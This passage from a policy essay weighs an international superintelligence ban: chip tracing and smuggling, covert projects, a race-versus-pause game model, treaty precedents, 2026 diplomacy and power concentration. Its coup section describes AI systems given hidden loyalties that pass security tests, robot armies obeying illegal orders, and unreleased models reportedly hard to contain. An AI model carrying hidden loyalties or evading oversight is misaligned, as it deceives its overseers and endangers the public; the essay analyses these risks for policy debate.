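Under this schedule from Scher and colleagues, governments would find clusters of most sizes at about the time those clusters could first complete a forbidden run. Scher and colleagues are confident that governments could find sites with 10,000 chips or more, but unsure about sites with 1,000. They expect the search to become quite difficult below 100 chips.

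US export controls, which forbid selling the best chips to China, have already tested how well a government can trace chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), or roughly a third of China's AI compute. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of them. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found Chinese universities and research institutes buying restricted Nvidia chips through uncredentialed companies, which bundled the chips into much larger contracts. American officials have responded to the smuggling by hiding location trackers in some suspicious shipments, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*.

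So hundreds of thousands of chips can get past a government that is trying to stop them. But stopping them was harder than it would be under a treaty, because the Chinese government had no duty to help. Under a treaty, inspectors could enter the country where the chips ended up and compare the number sold with the number declared. Smuggled chips would still be a problem, because their paperwork is false.

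### Checking what the chips do

The treaty would let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would also have to distinguish running a model from training one. With present methods, chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running it. Slow cables between groups of chips should therefore permit ordinary use while blocking large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers this method promising because it is harder to fake than other simple measurements and engineers could probably implement it with existing technology. But the method is specific to how language models are built today. Data centre owners could also declare each job, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check that the results match.

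Cameras, seals and resident inspectors already exist. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites. Engineers still have to build a chip that reports its own use and that a capable government cannot tamper with. In 2025 Scher and colleagues expected this to take two to five years, though weaker versions might be ready within months. *Introducing Plan A* allows one to two years for the monitoring devices its data centres would need. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

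Now that models can do some AI research, a data centre could also bring superintelligence closer without training anything. Slow cables would not reveal this, because designing a better training method, like answering customers' questions, only requires running a model. Someone would have to monitor what people ask the models to do. AI companies already do this to catch users who want biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how thorough this monitoring is.

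People who work on a hidden project may be its greatest weakness. Scher and colleagues would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, cancel any contract that required their silence, and offer them and their families asylum. Suppose each of *n* staff members has a probability *q* of reporting the project in any year, independently of the others. The chance that it stays secret for *t* years is

$$P = (1-q)^{nt}.$$

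If each staff member independently has a 0.1% chance per year of exposing a secret project, a project with 500 staff has an 8% chance of staying secret for five years, and one with 50 staff has a 78% chance. These numbers are invented, and a government could lower this risk by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely. But a project that needs thousands of chips also needs electricians, engineers and suppliers, whereas a few people could look for a better algorithm without telling anyone.

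After a tip-off, the council could order a short-notice inspection, up to 20 times a year in each country. The host would have 24 hours to open the site. That is long enough to erase a model but probably too short to remove 10,000 chips unnoticed, because officials could search vehicles leaving the site.

### The untraced 1.5%

Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, and governments could find many of the others through customer records. The plan treats all of the remaining 1.5% as hidden by a rival.

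The untraced 1.5% would be about 330,000 chips, half as many as smugglers had already taken into China. This assumes a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The stock figure is rough because it is inferred from the blog of a software company, SoftwareSeni, which put Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips at about 3% of the total.

A network of 330,000 H100s could reach the treaty's limit of $10^{24}$ operations in about 50 minutes, and a thousand times that in five weeks. But the chips would draw 230 megawatts, so they would be easy to see if they were all at one site. To keep every site below 10,000 chips, the owner would need at least 34 sites, each with its own staff and electricity supply.

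In the *AI 2040* scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, so 1.5% would be 3 million. The AI Futures Project expects a real covert project to get fewer. It modelled a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, and concluded with 80% confidence that the effort could take between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The covert project in the scenario has about 500,000 chips.

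The AI Futures Project then combined this with a model of AI progress. A covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal, so it could run far fewer experiments. It would struggle to use the legal expert-level AIs for its research, because inspectors monitor what they do, and it would have to avoid discovery for years. The AI Futures Project's best guess is a 10% chance that a covert project would build AI that matches top human experts, undetected, before 2040. If two independent projects each had those odds, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 19%.

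These are modelled estimates, and team members had different intuitions about them. They are also very sensitive to algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a thirtyfold shortage of chips disappears in a little over three years. Plan A's estimate is plausible only if the regulators greatly slow algorithmic progress or the hidden project benefits little from it.

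### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

If a treaty fixes the limit at $L$ operations and better methods make each operation *r* times as effective every year, then after *t* years a legal run is equivalent to

$$E = L\,r^{t}$$

operations with the original methods. If the compute needed for a capability halves every year, *r* is 2, and after ten years a legal run can achieve what once took about a thousand times as much compute. The threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use comes from a 2024 study of past models. AI does much more of the research now than it did then, so today's rate may be higher.

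| Yearly gain from better algorithms | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 8 times | 32 times | 1,024 times |
| Threefold | 27 times | 243 times | 59,049 times |
| Threefold trend at half speed | 5 times | 16 times | 243 times |

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. If the commenter is right, a fixed limit would weaken 243-fold in a decade even under a treaty that restricts research (third row).

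Progress is also uneven. According to Scher and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, which amounted to roughly two years' progress in one step. Inspectors might get no warning of the next such discovery.

A ban could also slow the trend itself. Another commenter estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. Some methods help only in very large models, and researchers need many chips to discover which ones work. If this is right, a ban on large training runs would also stop much of the research that threatens the ban. But limits on chips give researchers a reason to use them more efficiently. Kyle Chan testified to a US House committee that Chinese AI companies, short of chips because of export controls, turned to better algorithms and engineering to keep up with American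 companies.

### Scattered clusters and home computers

A developer could also split a run among many small sites. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices, and each would be small enough to run outside the monitored facilities. With no loss of efficiency, they would perform $10^{24}$ operations in a week. If slow internet links wasted 90% of their capacity, they would need only ten weeks.

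MIRI's draft prohibits linking clusters in this way. Inspectors might notice the purchases or the network traffic, but they would have to watch many more places. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that as training across scattered sites improves, even sites with only hundreds of chips may be difficult to exempt. Spreading compute among more owners, as supporters of distributed power want, would add more sites to inspect.

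Home computers would be the last stage. A single H100 would need 32 years to perform $10^{24}$ operations today. After five years of threefold annual progress, it could train an equally capable model in 48 days, provided it had enough memory. Few homes have an H100, but ordinary computers are improving too. Alexander thinks that once a dangerous AI can be trained on a university laboratory's hardware, a deal between governments that do not trust each other becomes impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few machines.

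### Lower limits, secret research or open research

Governments could lower the limits as algorithms improve, but this would work for only a short time. To keep up with threefold annual progress, the threshold would have to fall from 16 H100s to a single chip in about two and a half years, or in five years at half that pace. After that, governments would have to monitor individual machines, which Scher and colleagues want to avoid.

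They therefore want to stop the research. The leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in organisations whose work comes close to prohibited research. They could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet weapons scientists. The draft forbids anyone to publish, teach or fund prohibited research. This has a precedent in American law, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, though no court has settled whether that is constitutional.

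Most researchers would probably obey a ban, and prohibiting publication would keep a discovery in one laboratory from reaching thousands of others. But Scher and colleagues admit that a small group working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers might escape notice. Research secrets also leak. In testimony to the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) listed algorithms and unwritten knowledge of how to train models among the things China may want to steal.

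Plan A would instead make nearly all research public, and outsiders could run the same experiments as a company's own researchers. The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at METR, says this would greatly help inspectors. When METR assessed the risk at several AI companies, it had to justify its questions in advance, and the companies could remove information from the published report. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door, without seeing the building's plans. With open research, experts at rival companies could spot a violation themselves. The author acknowledges that companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead.

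Openness makes it easier to check the companies that inspectors already know about, but it also helps covert projects, which could read every published discovery and publish nothing. People could also apply new methods to open-weight models already in circulation. To counter this, Plan A would steer companies towards improvements that need so much compute that a hidden project could not copy them.

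Keeping AI research secret raises a similar problem. A commenter on Plan A proposed that American and Chinese officials work in each other's laboratories and that governments punish researchers who share advanced methods. Another participant replied that if these laboratories discovered a very efficient route to superintelligence, both governments would know about it and each could secretly use it. A Plan A author added that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe.

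The better policy depends on how much computing power the next important discoveries require. If they require a huge data centre, publishing them adds little risk, because inspectors can find the data centre. If a few hundred chips are enough, publication could quickly make the ban unenforceable, and secrecy would probably only delay this. MIRI's restrictions protect better against a route to superintelligence that needs few chips, because they are meant to prevent anyone from finding it.

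### Trust in declarations and inspectors

*Introducing Plan A* describes the deal as "trustless", meaning it would work even if each side expected the other to cheat. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that each government would still have to trust the monitoring devices, the inspectors, the rules for what counts as evidence and the other government's first count of its own chips. He adds that the AI Futures Project itself rates core work on physical inspection, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or behind schedule. In the scenario, the system goes from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

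Defenders of verification can reply that no single check has to be perfect. A government hiding 10,000 chips would have to falsify sales records, disguise the power supply, keep the staff quiet and conceal the site from a rival's satellites. If each of these four checks had a 50% chance of missing the site, and they failed independently, the site would escape all four about 6% of the time. Under MIRI's draft, the parallel American and Chinese investigations would add another check.

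However, the checks are not fully independent when one government controls the sales records, the power company and the police. The first count is the weakest point, because chips left out of it would not show up as missing later. Foreign manufacturers' records would help identify those chips, but would help much less with chips that China makes itself.

The missing monitoring technology is less of an obstacle to a strict ban than to Plan A. If inspectors cannot tell what a data centre is doing, MIRI's draft requires its owner to switch the chips off, and inspectors can confirm the shutdown with existing tools. The shutdown would also stop useful AI until better devices were ready. Plan A needs those devices much sooner because it keeps large data centres running and lets development continue. Friedman grants that large data centres and chip factories are easier to observe than ordinary software,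 but would start with narrower obligations and limited inspections.

Someone who expects a fatal superintelligence by 2030 could reasonably accept a ban that leaves a 10% chance of a covert project succeeding by 2040. If they became convinced that home computers would be powerful enough to build a superintelligence within five years, they would have to treat the ban as a short delay and use it to build defences or make progress on alignment. Better detection would do less to persuade people who oppose a ban because they distrust its enforcers. But it would make Buterin's emergency cut in compute more practical, since governments would need to find old chips that lack his proposed off-switch.

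## Whether states would join a treaty and keep to it

Inspections are useful only if the countries with large AI industries sign the treaty. The usual objection is that they wouldn't, because a ban is a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made this case against FLI's Statement in October 2025. He pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. He warned that if the United States stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

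### The moratorium game

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that the objection fails if governments are afraid enough of losing control. Two of them work for FLI, including its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, so they are hardly neutral, but readers can check the algebra.

The model has two states, and each chooses once between racing and pausing. Racing improves a state's chance of getting superintelligence first, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the system, which is a catastrophe for both states. Pausing is slower and completely safe. A safe win is worth 1. Losing to a rival whose system stays under control is worth $1-W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. A catastrophe costs each state $C$, so if $C$ is 1, it is as bad as a safe win is good. The expected payoff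 of state *i* against state *j* is

$$U_i = p_i\,[s_i-(1-s_i)C] + (1-p_i)\,[s_j(1-W)-(1-s_j)C],$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that state *i* wins and $s_i$ is the chance that its system would stay under control, which is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races.

Suppose the two states are equally capable and the loser gets nothing ($W=1$). If both race or both pause, each wins half the time. Roussel and colleagues plot two levels of technological uncertainty. At the lower level, a state that races while its rival pauses wins 82% of the time. The table shows what one state can expect.

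| Choices | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

When $C$ is 1, the critics are right. Each state does better by racing, whether its rival pauses (0.57 against 0.50) or races (0.28 against 0.06), so both race and each gets 0.28 instead of the 0.50 it would get if both paused. When $C$ is 5, a state does much worse by cheating on a rival that pauses (0.08) than by pausing too (0.50). But a state that expects its rival to race will still race, so mutual pausing and mutual racing can both last, and the obstacle is mistrust. When $C$ is 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does.

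A state does best by pausing alongside a pausing rival once

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)(1-p)-1.$$

Here *s* is 0.85, *p* is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and $\sigma$ measures the uncertainty (0.1 in this example). The threshold is about 1.6, which is fairly low if the catastrophe is human extinction. Pausing while the rival races requires a $C$ of about 8.9.

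The threshold falls to 0.8 if the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning. A state with less to lose from coming second has less reason to cheat, so supporters of a ban have a practical reason to want the benefits of AI shared widely.

The model makes a ban look more attractive than it should by assuming that two states that pause still get a superintelligence in the end, built safely, and that one of them wins. Under a real ban, nobody might get one for decades. If governments valued that outcome no more highly than losing the race, the threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 5.7. The states also choose only once, so the model cannot represent a treaty that works for five years and then decays.

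### When only one side is afraid

Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know how harmful losing control would be, but leaders act on what they believe. Suppose government A thinks this harm, $C$, is 5 and government B thinks it is 1. B will race whatever A does. A then expects −0.43 from pausing and −0.33 from racing, so it races too, even though it regards the race as a disaster.

But A would have a lot to bargain with, because it would gain 0.83 if both paused instead of racing, while B gains only 0.07 by cheating on a joint pause. A could offer trade concessions or threaten sanctions until B preferred to pause, provided A could check whether B had paused.

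*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people who expect states to defect are imagining leaders who don't understand the danger. A reckless government might accept a 5% chance of killing everyone in return for a 95% chance of great power. If its leaders thought superintelligence would almost certainly kill them too, they would have no reason to build it.

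The model supports this. With the speed advantage held fixed, a government that sees a 1% risk in racing will join a rival in pausing only if $C$ is at least 38. At a 5% risk, $C$ must be at least about 7. At 95%, the government does better by pausing even if its rival races and $C$ is zero, because a race would almost never produce a usable superintelligence.

Persuading leaders that the risk is anywhere near 95% is the difficult part. In the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment, well-informed people whose estimates ranged from about 0.1% to 20% barely changed them after discussing the question at length. Yudkowsky and Soares would rely on force if a leader remained unconvinced. They expect that even a doubter would not want to test the United States, China, Russia and other powers if they all believed that their survival was at stake and said so clearly. Their website cites the American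 strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. Force could work against a small country, but it would not work if the doubter were the United States or China.

### Precedents in arms control and the ozone layer

Advocates often point out that governments have agreed to give up dangerous technologies before. In a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath cited a 1980s nuclear treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention as agreements reached in equally turbulent times (Hansard, 2026). The success of such treaties has depended heavily on how much governments wanted what they were giving up.

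The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. Nearly every country belongs to it, only nine have nuclear weapons, and several that could easily build them, such as Japan and Germany, have not. Members without the bomb got access to civilian nuclear technology, international inspectors kept track of their nuclear material, and many were under American protection. The treaty failed where governments thought the bomb was vital to their security. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

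A ban on superintelligence would require more of the strongest countries than the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which let five powers keep their weapons. The leaders in AI would have to stop first. The world has also survived several failures of non-proliferation, because nuclear states deter one another, but it might not survive even one failure of a superintelligence ban. But leaders have more reason to fear their own superintelligence than their own bombs. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to turn on its owner, and that a president could hardly use one to become dictator at home. He thinks both could happen with AI.

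The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and more than 98% of countries have ratified it. In 2023, its inspectors confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile, which belonged to the United States. Giving these weapons up was fairly easy because they are of limited use against soldiers with masks and protective suits, and because chemical companies cooperated with inspections. Syria joined in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons anyway. When other governments proposed sanctions in the UN Security Council in 2017, Russia and China vetoed them. MIRI's draft treaty would have a similar weakness, since its council acts by consensus. Superintelligence is also far more tempting than nerve gas, because it might bring its owner enormous wealth as well as military power.

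The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to found it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 one of its plants in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments had suspicions, but they learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. This weakens the case for relying on whistleblowers to expose a covert AI project, because a police state kept a huge workforce fairly quiet for well over a decade. Large training runs should be easier to find, since they need data centres visible to satellites. Secret research into algorithms is more like secret biological weapons work, which is hard to detect because a weapons laboratory can look much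 like a vaccine laboratory.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most successful of the four. About two dozen countries signed it at first, and universal ratification took until 2009, although Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that every country signed within two years. Companies had found substitutes for the chemicals, richer members paid poorer ones to switch, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. After 2012, scientists noticed from air samples that emissions of one banned chemical were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted. Air sampling cannot detect a forbidden algorithm. Specialised AI could replace superintelligence for some purposes, such as designing drugs, but countries might also want superintelligence in order to dominate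 the world, a motive they never had for making refrigerants.

### Diplomacy and public opinion in 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they have not come close to negotiating a ban. After a summit in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted soon afterwards that Washington had not issued a similar statement.

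Trump and Xi met again in Washington on 25 September. They agreed to continue the dialogue and to discuss a way of notifying each other of AI incidents, but they made no binding agreement, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, reported "no specific new AI developments". *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) adds that Trump wanted to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If that usage lasts, negotiators will need another term for what a ban would prohibit.

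The difference between the two governments was clearer in Shenzhen on 19 November, when Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the main achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike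 or that a general once approved the software. Even a strict version would restrict only how armies use AI, leaving companies free to build superintelligence.

In Lord Hunt's debate on whether ministers would propose an international moratorium, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the British government, did not say whether it supported one. Instead, she described Britain's existing regulators, its AI Security Institute and its work with other countries. She also said that Britain's resilience and strategic advantage depend on being competitive in AI, which is close to the reasoning that keeps both players racing in a prisoner's dilemma. Some of the peers who feared superintelligence were also pessimistic about a moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones called it "highly desirable" but didn't think it possible in the short term, because she expected Trump to obstruct it.

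Lord Hunt and Baroness Foster both cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said at Davos that month that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. His position fits the middle column of the table, where a player wants to stop only if the others do.

Voters seem more willing than governments. In FLI's poll, 64% wanted nobody to build superintelligence until it is safe. Roussel and colleagues cite American polls from 2023 in which about 60% supported a six-month pause in AI development, 61% thought AI posed risks to humanity, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned that it would cause extinction. They argue that fear of losing control is rising and changing policy, but polls that ask different questions can't establish a trend. In January 2025, Trump revoked one of the policies they cite, President Biden's 2023 order that developers share safety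 tests with the government. People who tell pollsters they favour a pause also may not accept sanctions or a military strike to enforce it.

### Why China might refuse

Critics also argue that China would never accept a treaty that made America's lead permanent. The moratorium game shows why a country that is behind is harder to satisfy. Suppose the leader would win 95% of the time if both states paused. The leader then gains nothing by racing, however low it puts the cost of losing control. The other state could raise its chance of winning from 5% to 19% by racing, so it pauses only if $C$ is at least 3.9, compared with 1.6 for equal rivals.

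How much of America's lead a treaty would preserve depends on its terms. MIRI's training limits would be the same for both countries, so China could catch up with the United States in the training that is still allowed. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their proposal. But the United States would probably still have many more chips, and better existing models to run on them. Each government could therefore reject the same treaty because it thought the treaty favoured the other.

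Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously yet and believe that time is on their side. He expects them to become interested in a deal if they conclude they can't catch up before the United States has a superintelligence. They would then have a reason to sign, because a treaty would freeze an American lead that would otherwise grow much larger. He guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, since a country in the lead is more inclined to think things are going well. Rendall and colleagues also see little sign so far that China is set on racing to superintelligence, which weakens the claim that America must race because China will.

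American export controls may have made a deal harder to reach. Smuggling has scattered chips across China, and Kokotajlo worries that the Chinese government may not know where they all are. If so, it could not prove its good faith even if it wanted to comply.

### How a deal could collapse

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. The estimate is a loose guess, and Kokotajlo has already changed his, according to Lawfare. He argues that what is politically possible can change quickly. The Trump administration went from opposing almost all AI regulation to blocking the release of Anthropic's models. In about 100 war games his team has run, players representing governments often agreed to shut AI down worldwide, though not in most games. They usually did so too late, after a superintelligence had escaped control.

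A signed deal might not last. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, cites a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years. Combined with the estimate of adoption, this implies a 2.5–10% chance that governments agree to such a deal and keep it intact for a decade.

If the risk of collapse stayed constant, a 50% chance over ten years would mean about 6.7% a year. A treaty would then have a 12.5% chance of lasting 30 years and a 0.4% chance of lasting the 80 years that Yudkowsky and Soares's website suggests might be enough. But the risk may fall as governments get used to the treaty, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted for more than 55 years. The record of agreements between Washington and Moscow is less encouraging. The United States left the 1987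 missile treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating, and New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

If the treaty collapsed, the world could be in more danger than if there had been no deal, because the chips built in the meantime would speed up an intelligence explosion, about 25-fold by 2033 in the *AI 2040* scenario. Forethought points out that forbidden methods would accumulate too. Regulators under Plan A would forbid the use of the most dangerous published discoveries, so a cheater could adopt them all at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to try. If a government feared that any of them might get a superintelligence within a week, it would be tempted to cheat first.

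As a remedy, Plan A would put the new data centres where a rival can destroy them and fill them with chips that stop working unless the rival keeps sending a code. Both countries would keep a reserve of older chips, in roughly the proportions they had before the deal. This gives China a reason not to destroy the new data centres. By 2040 it would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much if both sides destroyed their new data centres. The arrangement gets harder with more than two powers, because the United States might have to rely on China to destroy a European data centre beyond American reach.

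Friedman objects that vulnerable data centres could themselves cause a conflict. Countries can hide nuclear submarines, so they can safely wait during a false alarm. But a government whose data centres are exposed might seize or sabotage its rival's before losing its own.

Kokotajlo replies that destruction is meant to be extremely costly, so that governments use it only against something they fear even more. He concedes that the threat could fail. A new American president might accept a company's claim to have found a safe route to superintelligence, and other governments might have doubts but not be frightened enough to wreck their own economies, so the United States would go ahead. He still prefers this to the present race, because the world would have had several more years to study the problem.

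The other remedy is Tom Davidson's proposed freeze on new chips and data centres. Anyone who wanted to race after a treaty collapsed would first have to build new ones, which takes years. Supporters of a treaty who expect it to fail within a decade therefore have good reason to prefer a ban that restricts hardware. They also have reason to spend the decade on vaccines, air filters and secure software, which would still work after the treaty ended.

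## Which strategy concentrates power more

A treaty that lasted for decades would give its enforcers special powers for just as long. Supporters of distributed power fear this would lead to tyranny. Supporters of a ban see a similar danger in the companies and governments now racing to build superintelligence. Spreading AI may still leave power concentrated if a few owners keep most of the chips.

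### How AI could replace a plotter's accomplices

Anyone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep governing and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this obstacle even in established democracies. They mean systems that surpass top human experts at skills such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and can control robots able to replace soldiers.

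Robots could make a coup easier than human soldiers would, because they might all make the same decision about whether to refuse. In 1967, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin. Suppose a coup needs 60 soldiers, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing or warning someone. The chance that none of them does is $0.95^{60}$, or about 5%. If 60 robots run copies of one model that also has a 5% chance of refusing, the copies will probably all make the same choice, so the chance that none refuses is about 95%. These percentages are invented, and real soldiers' decisions are not fully independent because they influence one another.

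A leader could acquire obedient robots openly. A president who commands the armed forces can insist that military AI follow presidential orders, and in a crisis the army may buy it hastily. If developers train it to obey both the law and the president without specifying which takes priority, it may follow an illegal order from the president.

The head of an AI company could seize power secretly. Once AI systems have replaced the company's researchers, the chief executive could order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors. Eventually the army might buy a system that had inherited this loyalty. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought hidden loyalties would still be crude and hard to build in unnoticed, but they expected both limits to weaken as AI took over AI research.

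A small group could also rely on much better AI than everyone else has. It could hack the army's robots, or design drones and build them in an automated factory with no workers to raise the alarm.

These methods can work together. In one imagined case, the US government merges all advanced AI development into a single project in 2030. The project's director replaces the human researchers with AIs that answer only to him, and they make every new model secretly loyal to him. The models pass the security tests because no outside organisation has AI good enough to find the hidden loyalty, and the army installs them in its drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director has robots surround the White House. After such a coup, strikes would achieve little, because AI could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could even replace the people who had supported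 the coup.

Davidson and colleagues do not say how many leaders would want to do this. Past coups with a handful of troops succeeded because the rest of the army stood aside, whereas soldiers in a mature democracy might fight back. The danger is therefore greatest if armies automate widely or one group gets a large secret lead. The danger does not depend on misaligned AI, so someone convinced that developers could control their systems would still have this reason to fear an unrestrained race.

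Banning only superintelligence would not remove the danger of a coup, because an AI could run a robot army without being better than people at nearly everything. The FLI Statement would leave such an AI legal. MIRI's training limits would probably prevent it from being built, since they are well below what leading companies already use. Plan A would allow expert-level AI in every field by 2035, so it has to prevent coups in other ways.

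### The models that companies keep to themselves

Davidson and colleagues expected companies to withhold their most powerful systems from the public for safety reasons, and this has begun to happen. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2", which it used heavily for coding and data generation and had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described it as a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than the step up to Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI said it would at first give only trusted testers access to the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model.

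By November the gap seemed much larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

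OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may slow down or hold back even when that is costly. Nobody in Mills' report accuses the executives of planning to seize power, although some employees fear the executives will put profit before safety. But good intentions are a weak safeguard if a few people can use an AI much stronger than any that regulators, courts or rivals have. Outsiders would need to know who may use the internal models, for what purposes and with how much compute.

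Automated research could widen the gap between an AI company and its customers, just as it would widen a gap between rivals. Davidson has estimated a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after research is fully automated. If that happened, a company that waited four months to release its models could be three years ahead of its customers.

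Both camps can cite the gap between the AI that companies use internally and the AI they sell as evidence. If the best models stay inside two companies, publishing weaker ones does not create a balance of power, and a ban on training would at least stop the gap from growing. But if governments shut down only the public versions, the gap would widen. *AI 2040* recommends that companies limit this gap, and the blogger 1a3orn, who is a critic of Plan A, also supports a limit.

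### What enforcement would require

A ban would give governments considerable power through chip registers, inspections, limits on research and threats of force. Plan A would add checks on new training runs. According to *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a full shutdown would need no digital access to the data centres, because there would be no new research to check.

A strict ban might therefore intrude less on ordinary users than a looser one, though it would intrude more on researchers. It would lose some of its privacy advantage if governments also had to monitor how people use existing models.

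Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) argues that critics exaggerate the burden of Plan A's chip rules. Alexander is not neutral, since he wrote some of Plan A's text. He compares the rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax, which require manufacturers and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. Those controls inconvenience doctors and patients, but a month's supply still costs about $14 and nobody calls the result a police state. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile in how annoying its regulations are. Chip regulation is also growing without a treaty. In January 2026 the Trump administration introduced rules that require chipmakers to check the identity and physical security of some customers. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best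 bargaining chip* (2026) describes a bill, the Chip Security Act, that aims to stop anyone from diverting American chips to China.

The comparison with medicines works well for factories but less well for data centres. A pharmacy's records show what a patient takes, while a data centre may process a company's plans, a politician's strategy and a teenager's confessions. Alexander answers that AI companies already read some of this. Months before a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI had banned the killer's account, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police. The example shows that users already have little privacy, but it doesn't show that giving governments access too would be harmless.

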